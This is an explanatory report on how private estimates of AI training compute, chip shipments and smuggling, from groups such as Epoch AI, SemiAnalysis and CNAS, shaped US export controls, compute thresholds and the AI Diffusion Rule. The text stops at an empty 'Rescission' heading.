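# How private estimates of computing power and chip flows shape US export controls and AI governance

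## What do the estimates measure, and how do they reach officials?

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. That same month, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers whose training runs passed a certain amount of computing power. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip exports to the middle tier. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

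Each of these measures depends on a quantity, such as the speed of a chip, the amount of computation used to train a model or the computing power that a country may import. Chipmakers publish the speed of their chips. Most of the other quantities are either recorded only in company files or not recorded at all, so outside analysts estimate them. Their estimates circulate widely in Washington, but people disagree about how much they have shaped the rules. One complaint is that policy rests on numbers that are secret, weak or shaped by lobbying.

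### Why the figures are private

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, publishes its revenue but not how many chips of each model went to each customer. It may not know where they all end up. Its chips go to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which sell to cloud companies, sometimes through several layers of resellers. The law gives these companies little reason to check where the chips go after they sell them, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew about the violation, but it reportedly hesitates to do so.

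AI laboratories seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, because competitors could learn a lot about their methods and costs from the figure. Smugglers don't report their shipments. BIS has little capacity to find out for itself. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law limits what those officers can investigate inside China.

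### FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. When a laboratory does not publish the total, an analyst can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their advertised speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 percent of their advertised 16-bit speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider usually has to guess at least two of the four inputs, and the errors in those guesses multiply.

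BIS measures single chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because makers' data sheets count each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the bit length. BIS uses the highest figure the maker claims, so nobody has to test the chip.

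Nvidia advertises 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, so the chip's TPP is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. The 16-bit speed gives nearly the same result (989.4 × 16), because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the BIS definition excludes it. The main control threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. BIS still uses TPP in its November 2026 rule on remote access, the renting of chips in data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That equals about 758 H100s.

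Analysts more often use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, bases the conversion on each chip's dense 8-bit speed. An older A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and a newer B200 counts as more than two.

The conversion leaves out a lot, including memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly when running a model for users. Epoch AI's collection of hardware data, *AI chips*, includes an estimate that covers both. On that measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Estimates of the same shipment can therefore differ considerably depending on how one expects the buyer to use it.

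### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI works mostly from public material. It estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and national shares from customs records and data on domestic production. To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated sales among large buyers, using their filings, their capital spending, and Epoch's own study of large data centers. It also uses other analysts' estimates, so one private estimate can become an input to another. The announcement names policymakers among the intended users.

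Two of its results show how much definitions matter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the ownership data. About 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in China, according to the customs data. The two figures need not conflict, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and covers a different period, but someone who saw only one would think China's share was about half, or about double, what the other suggests.

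SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells detailed supply-chain data to subscribers and publishes some of its findings in a newsletter. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) describes a comparison showing that more processors leave the Asian supply chain than turn up in data centers outside China. The paper puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at over 1.5 gigawatts of electric power, so estimating the number of chips requires another conversion. In March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate 1.5 gigawatts would be around a million chips, though the number depends on the generation of chip.

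SemiAnalysis does not disclose its private sources, but some of its evidence is public. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points and argue from price instead, since servers that average $350,000 to $450,000 each are unlikely to be ordinary ones. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, makes a narrower comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. "Consistent with" is as strong a claim as this kind of evidence supports, because it can show that something is missing from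 the records but not what was shipped.

Think tanks are the other main group. Besides CNAS, they include the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald worked when he co-wrote the CNAS paper, and RAND, a large policy research organization. The producers have different funding and interests, which affect how much to trust them. Chip makers have the best data but release the least of it.

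### How analysts estimate smuggling

Smuggling is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and computes a total, producing a range of possible totals.

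Their main scenario has many small sellers, supplied through shell companies. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips and verified 25 of them. The model allows for 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In a second scenario, one to ten cloud companies in Southeast Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 percent of them on to China. The authors gave a 75 percent chance to the small-seller scenario alone, 20 percent to both scenarios together, and 5 percent to the framework being wrong.

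The estimate depends mostly on the volume per seller. The news reports that the authors collected suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, and 70 sellers at that rate would move only 14,000. But 200 is the bottom of the modeled range. The geometric midpoints of the ranges for sellers and for chips per seller are about 75 and 1,565, which gives about 118,000 chips, close to the published median. The authors had a reason to model higher volumes, since reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Still, the typical seller in the model moves many more chips than the average in the reports, and nobody has directly observed how many a typical seller moves.

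As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which would imply roughly 100,000 chips across all the listings. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and some of the listings may be fake. They also say their method understates the difficulties of smuggling, because it starts from the ways a scheme could succeed. Their median estimate for 2024 is eleven times the one they gave in October 2023, when they put even odds on more than 12,500 chips being smuggled that year.

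Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling into China by combining separate estimates of two flows. Every smuggled chip is diverted from its declared buyer or destination, and then someone in China acquires it, usually through a reseller.

For diversion, Epoch listed the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the total. In one, federal prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro steered $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips the company had imported. Epoch counted the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's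 going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of them, without giving a number, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch discounts doubtful cases, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

The next input is the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light. Epoch's central value is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. It based the rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The rate is the weakest input, and it strongly affects the estimate. If 100,000 diverted chips were detected, the total would be a million at a rate of 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent. The diversion side of the estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

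The resale side gives 700,000. It takes the number of sellers and the volume per seller for 2024 from the CNAS model, then widens the range of sellers for 2025. It also allows for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when Washington had also blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls. The result is then scaled up to include chips that buyers brought in without a middleman. A weighted average of the two sides, with more weight on diversion, gives the headline figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

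That range is narrower than either side's alone because, as Epoch AI notes, averaging the two narrows it. The agreement between the two sides gives the estimate some support. Its agreement with the CNAS estimate is weaker support, because the resale side uses CNAS's assumptions. A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

The CNAS figure of 140,000 and Epoch's 660,000 are not directly comparable, so the difference does not show that smuggling more than quadrupled or that Epoch thinks CNAS was far too low. The CNAS figure counts chips of any model in one year. Epoch's is a cumulative total through 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, and by 2025 many of the smuggled chips were B200s, each of which counts as more than two H100s. For 2024 alone, Epoch's median is 169,000 chips, compared with 136,000 from the CNAS model. In H100-equivalents the gap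 is wider, 159,000 to 103,000, because Epoch assumed a newer mix of chips.

### Routes into government

Some estimates are written for a decision officials are about to make. When Washington was considering sales to China of Nvidia's B30A, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled. With B30A sales, the advantage would fall below four times. Grunewald and Fist went further and drafted a regulation in their appendix. It would require owners to report to BIS, with serial numbers, whenever more than 100 controlled items changed hands or location abroad within three months.

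The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also takes comments on its published rules, and is accepting them on *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) until January 2027. A company can mark its figures as business confidential and file a public version without them, so BIS may be weighing shipment data that no outside analyst can check.

Congress hears numbers in testimony and gathers them in committee reports, which the think tanks then cite in their turn. It does not always get the number it wants. In December 2026 senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. He gave no count, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

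Private briefings are harder to trace, but the Megaspeed audit shows roughly how they work. Officials depended on Nvidia for a count of its own customer's chips. Nvidia carried out the audit at the government's request and told officials which data center operators it had visited. Two of the eight later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, Grunewald reports.

Analysts also take government posts. Saif Khan co-wrote a 2020 report on AI chips at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and later became director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council. Analysts who make such moves bring their ways of measuring into government, though it is hard to trace any single estimate by this route.

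### Three grades of influence

Private estimates can reach officials by so many routes that it is easy to overstate their influence on any given rule. The evidence of influence comes in three grades. The strongest is citation, where a rule, an official letter or an official's testimony names the estimate or its author. A citation shows that officials had the estimate, though they may have used it only to support a decision they had already made.

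A match between a paper and a later rule is weaker evidence that the paper influenced officials. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The CNAS paper had described smuggling through Southeast Asia and noted that BIS could extend its controls to countries that smugglers use for re-export. But BIS could have relied on the same newspapers and indictments as the think tanks, and it has intelligence that they lack.

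The weakest connection to policy is interpretation after the fact, where a commentator uses a private figure to explain what a rule means. For example, translating 12,000,000 TPP into 758 H100s helps a reader picture the threshold, but it doesn't show that anyone at BIS started from a number of H100s.

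## Where did the thresholds for chips and training runs come from?

BIS limits chips by their speed, which manufacturers publish, so officials could write the first controls without estimates. Limits on training runs are harder to set and to check, because usually only the developer knows how much computing a run used.

### The chip tests of 2022 and 2023

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included data transfer speed because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly pass results to one another.

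Both numbers fit Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Nvidia advertised 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Stronger evidence comes from August 2022, when Nvidia told investors that the government now required licenses for the A100, the H100 and any future chip roughly equal to the A100 in peak speed and link speed. So officials seem to have picked a product they wanted to stop and drawn the line just under it. It is less clear why the A100 was the right product. The rule's background section discusses nuclear weapons design, military planning and surveillance, but it doesn't calculate how much computing any of these needs.

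The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with the same cut. Both chips kept their full speed for AI calculations. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower links.

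In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a license. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. Without this measure, a maker could have split the same silicon into smaller chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to connect. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a license if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

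A lighter control covered two further groups of chips, which exporters could often ship after notifying BIS instead of applying for a license. The first group had a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and the second had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS said it was controlling chips below the 2022 threshold because they were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications," as quoted in the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily.

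Nvidia's published specifications give these results for its main chips:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,831 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,831 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the second rule, and the chip falls just under two of that rule's limits, with a TPP 32 points below 2,400 and a density a little below 3.2.

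SemiAnalysis objects that advertised speeds are a poor guide to what chips can do. In tests it published in December 2024, the H100 reached about 720 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against an advertised 989. The MI300X, a rival chip from AMD, reached about 620, against an advertised 1,307. Because TPP is based on advertised speeds, the MI300X scores about a third higher than the H100, although it was slower in the tests. Training runs achieve even less, because chips spend time waiting for data.

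This matters little for the legal status of either chip, since both are far over the 4,800 threshold, but it matters more to an analyst who wants to know what a buyer could train with a given shipment.

### Memory and the H20

Like the H100-equivalent, TPP ignores memory. When a model writes an answer, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can answer. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The rule covered memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its area, again a ratio that anyone could compute from a data sheet. BIS wrote that every such stack then in production exceeded this threshold, so the exact number made little difference.

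The rule covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a processor, so it left out the H20. That chip has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). SemiAnalysis pointed out in late 2023 that the H20 would beat the H100 at running some language models. In January 2025 the leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the White House to consider restricting the chip.

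The government restricted the H20 on April 9, 2025, in a letter to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's filing, the new license requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of them, and officials said the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer. A week later, the House committee published a report on DeepSeek that cited a private estimate, from SemiAnalysis, that the laboratory had about 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s. The report came too late to have caused the restriction. The earlier argument about memory may have had more influence because it matches the terms of the letter, though officials could have read the same specifications themselves.

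Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and connected its release to a trade deal over rare earths. Supporters of the sales also argued that Huawei would otherwise take the market, but that depended on how many chips Huawei could make. The main official figure came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who had told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Outsiders could not check his estimate because BIS did not publish the basis for it.

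### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that was housed in a single data center, connected by fast networking, and theoretically capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

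The cluster threshold equals the combined 16-bit speed advertised for about 101,000 H100s, or the 8-bit speed of half as many. The order does not specify which speed to use. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at a third of its maximum speed, would need 35 days to perform 10^26 operations.

To see how high 10^26 was, it helps to compare it with GPT-4, the most capable model on the market at the time. OpenAI had not published the training compute. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis reported that the company had used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 percent of their peak speed. The A100's advertised speed is 3.12 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, and 95 days are about 8.2 million seconds. At a third of peak speed this gives:

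25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 1/3 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

A second calculation uses the size of the model instead of the hardware. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. SemiAnalysis put GPT-4 at roughly 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The agreement with the hardware-based estimate suggests the arithmetic is right, but both sets of inputs came from the same unnamed sources.

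The order was aimed at models that did not exist yet. If the estimate is right, its reporting threshold was nearly five times the computation used to train GPT-4, and OpenAI would have needed about 15 months to reach it with the same chips at the same efficiency.

The order does not explain why it used 10^26, and there seems to be no published official derivation. The best clue is that *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, gave 10^26 as an example of where a threshold might go. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, so the companies that would have to report had some part in the discussion from which the number may have come. But 10^26 is also the next power of ten above the outside estimate for GPT-4, so two groups could easily have chosen it separately.

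The threshold for biological models was much stricter, at 10^23 operations. After the order set this threshold, Epoch AI calculated that training one existing protein model, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM-100B, had used about six times that much computation.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. Companies would have had to report every quarter on large clusters and on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds. It did not name them, but it had surveyed developers in a pilot earlier that year, so its figure probably depended less on outside estimates than the order's thresholds had. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalized the regulation.

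### Where 10^26 survives

The threshold of 10^26 operations stayed in use after the order ended. BIS had just used it in the AI Diffusion Rule to define which models needed export controls, and states then adopted it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

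California's definition, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, counts the computing used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. This closes a loophole, since developers now put a great deal of computing into these later stages. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers that only pass the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

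By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. It must also consider federal thresholds, although the federal order that the number apparently came from is no longer in force.

### Do the best models still cross the line?

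In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer put this in doubt when he disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many had used considerably fewer. He also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

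Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. He even thought that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26, as 机器之心 reported. In his view, computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments and producing synthetic training data. This suggests that outsiders who know how many chips a company has can easily overestimate how many it used for a single training run.

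Kaplan gave no total for any particular model, so nobody can use his statement to correct existing estimates for individual models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, had confirmed that the totals include the later stages of training, so omitting those stages does not explain why the models fall below the threshold. But Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have passed 10^26. If one of them did, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer in California, although duties tied to a particular frontier model may not apply to its smaller models.

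DeepSeek's V3 is another example, and in this case the developer published the inputs for the calculation. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Yet it competed with GPT-4o when DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

Forecasters had mostly worried about the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold would cover too many models as computing got cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Both forecasts start from outside estimates of past training runs. If those estimates are too high for other companies as well as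 for Anthropic, the predicted counts are probably also too high. Raising the threshold would also leave more of the models that Kaplan describes below it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification and closer study, not as a measure of danger. Tests of the model would then help decide what precautions it needs. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can predict it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Under the paper's proposal, regulators would also update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

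I find this defense persuasive as far as it goes, but it has an awkward consequence for the number 10^26.

The threshold should be low, because the developer of a harmless model above it faces some paperwork, while a capable model below it may get no official scrutiny. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. GPT-4 would have been over that threshold by the outside estimate, though DeepSeek's V3 would still have been under it.

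## How did chip counts become caps on countries and buyers?

Until 2025, BIS controlled AI chips mainly by their speed and destination. The AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued on January 13 of that year, also limited how much computing power most countries could accumulate. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of the rule, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS said that Chinese companies were getting around the earlier controls by buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Other Chinese companies rented chips in data centers abroad.

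### Tiers, caps and conversions

The rule placed the United States and 18 allies in a top tier with almost no limits. The bottom tier was China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes, and BIS would continue to refuse nearly all sales to them. Everyone else fell in the middle, including Poland, Israel, India and Yemen. A company's tier depended on its own location and on where its parent company was based. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker. The rule would have treated Volvo as a Chinese company because its majority owner is Chinese.

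A buyer in a middle-tier country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Above that amount, the seller needed a license, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. A government that agreed to security terms with Washington could get its country's cap raised to up to double that amount. Companies that met strict security requirements could apply for their own, much larger allowances. Chips imported under those allowances did not count toward the country cap, and neither did the small unlicensed orders.

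The table converts these limits, and two reporting thresholds from BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), into chip counts. It uses a TPP of 15,831 for the H100 and about 60,000 for the GB300, a much more powerful Nvidia chip that came out later in 2025.

| Limit or threshold | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country cap, doubled by agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 26,300 |
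| Top-tier buyer's total that triggers a report to BIS | 253,000,000 | 16,000 | 4,200 |
| One buyer's yearly limit without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 450 |
| Unlicensed shipment that requires advance notice | 3,200,000 | 202 | 53 |

The H100 figures are all close to round numbers, so officials probably started with a number of H100s and converted it to TPP. For example, 50,000 H100s come to 791.6 million TPP, which rounds to the country cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, also gives the limits as roughly 50,000 and 1,700 advanced chips. Converting H100s to TPP requires no private estimate, because Nvidia publishes the chip's speed, but the conversion doesn't explain why anyone chose 50,000.

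The cap allows fewer chips as chips improve. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) (Harithas, 2025), calculates that a country could import 49,901 H100s, 21,987 of the newer B200s or 13,192 GB300s. All three options have the same computing power on paper, but a country that bought GB300s would get less in practice, because the chip gets its high TPP from 4-bit calculations. Nvidia advertises about 5,000 trillion operations per second for the GB300 at 8 bits, so the 13,192 GB300s could do only about two thirds of the 8-bit work of the 49,901 H100s. A fixed cap also shrinks relative to other countries' clusters as they grow.

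Even so, the cap was large by the standards of early 2025. It was more than six times the combined TPP of the 25,000 A100s on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Harithas describes the rule's objective as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which he places at 10^26 operations. But if one company got a country's whole allowance in H100s, linked them in one cluster and ran them at a third of their 16-bit speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 70 days. The country cap could serve that objective only if several buyers shared it, or if other conditions kept buyers from training a model at that scale.

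The rule was weaker against small orders. Patel and colleagues warned that smugglers might already be dealing in quantities below the yearly limit and could continue, though they would leave more of a paper trail. About 82 shell companies, each buying 1,700 H100s, could have acquired 140,000 in a year, the CNAS median estimate for all chips smuggled into China in 2024. Exporters would have had to send BIS a signed statement from each buyer, so officials would at least have had names to investigate.

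### What BIS gave as its reasons

The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites the Director of National Intelligence's annual threat assessment and a Department of Homeland Security report on AI and weapons of mass destruction. These support controlling advanced AI, but a general warning about weapons doesn't establish how many chips to allow. BIS explains in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it set totals for three years to make the rule predictable for industry while limiting the spread of the largest clusters. This explains the length of the period but not the size of the totals in TPP.

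BIS said it set the allowances for approved middle-tier companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, Gibson Dunn reports. Harithas converts the allowances to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027, for each company in each country. To choose these numbers, officials needed a forecast of the largest clusters, and the companies that build them don't publish all their plans. Officials could easily have used private information or outside estimates, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the assessment as BIS's own.

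Whether the 2025 allowance was about a year behind the largest American cluster depends on which outside figure one accepts for that cluster. Elon Musk's company xAI announced in 2024 that its Memphis cluster had 100,000 H100s, the same number as the limit for the end of 2025. But Harithas puts the cluster's 2024 capacity at only about a third of that. If he is right, an approved company could have built something three times the size of the largest American cluster of the year before.

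### The 50, 75 and 7 percent limits

Large American cloud companies could get a single approval to build data centers in middle-tier countries. In return, they had to keep at least 50 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and at least 75 percent in the top tier as a whole, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). They could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

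Harithas compared these limits with SemiAnalysis's global data on data centers. More than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the top tier. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used the firm's data to look at individual companies, which is a better test because the limits applied to each company. They found that every major American cloud company would stay comfortably within the 50 and 75 percent limits for the next few years.

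The percentages didn't necessarily come from SemiAnalysis. Officials had a more direct source, since the White House says it consulted industry and others over ten months, and cloud companies know where their own chips are. Officials might also have picked 50 and 75 because they are round numbers. The comparison with SemiAnalysis's figures is an interpretation made after the fact, and it doesn't explain the 7 percent.

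The limits would have required little change from the cloud companies at first, but would have kept them from later moving most of their computing to wherever electricity was cheapest. SemiAnalysis was tracking about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction or planned in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

### Who objected, and who defended the rule

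Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the Biden administration had drafted the rule in secret and that the rule would weaken America's lead. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, predicted shortly before publication that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's data, in which more than three quarters of capacity was in countries the rule left almost unrestricted. Patel and colleagues thought total shipments might not fall much, because companies would build in top-tier countries instead or use approved American operators abroad. They still expected the loss of Chinese customers to hurt Nvidia.

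Foreign governments objected to their ranking as much as to the quantities. Harithas notes that Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, yet the rule put them in the middle tier. European Union officials worried about their access to chips. An article in the National Law Review criticized applying the same cap to every country, whether India or the Solomon Islands. The cap would have allowed about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 16 in the Solomon Islands. Harithas worried more about gradual drift than open defiance, with middle-tier countries building a modest AI industry of their own on openly published models, many of them Chinese.

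Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also called the rule "effectively regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, because it favored them over smaller cloud companies and foreign competitors. Their evidence shows who would have gained from the rule, but not who wrote its terms. Microsoft's later conduct also fits the charge poorly, since its president, Brad Smith, publicly asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to loosen the limits on middle-tier countries.

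The rule also had defenders outside government. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), a RAND paper, presented it as a way to turn the American lead in chips into influence over where and how securely other countries build AI. Anthropic supported the rule in a public comment in April 2025 and asked BIS to lower the amount that buyers could import without a license, to make smuggling harder. It also wanted countries with secure data centers to be able to get more chips by agreement. Anthropic buys computing power rather than selling chips, so it had less to lose than Nvidia, and it competes with the Chinese laboratories that the rule was meant to hold back.

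Much of this defense depends on whether buyers could have turned to China instead. Harithas thought Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term because it was one to two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing. Patel and colleagues likewise rejected the argument that China would use the rule to gain influence abroad. A later Trump administration estimate supported them. Kessler, the head of BIS, put Huawei's maximum for 2025 at 200,000 chips, which would have filled only about four country caps even if each chip had matched an H100.

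### Rescission

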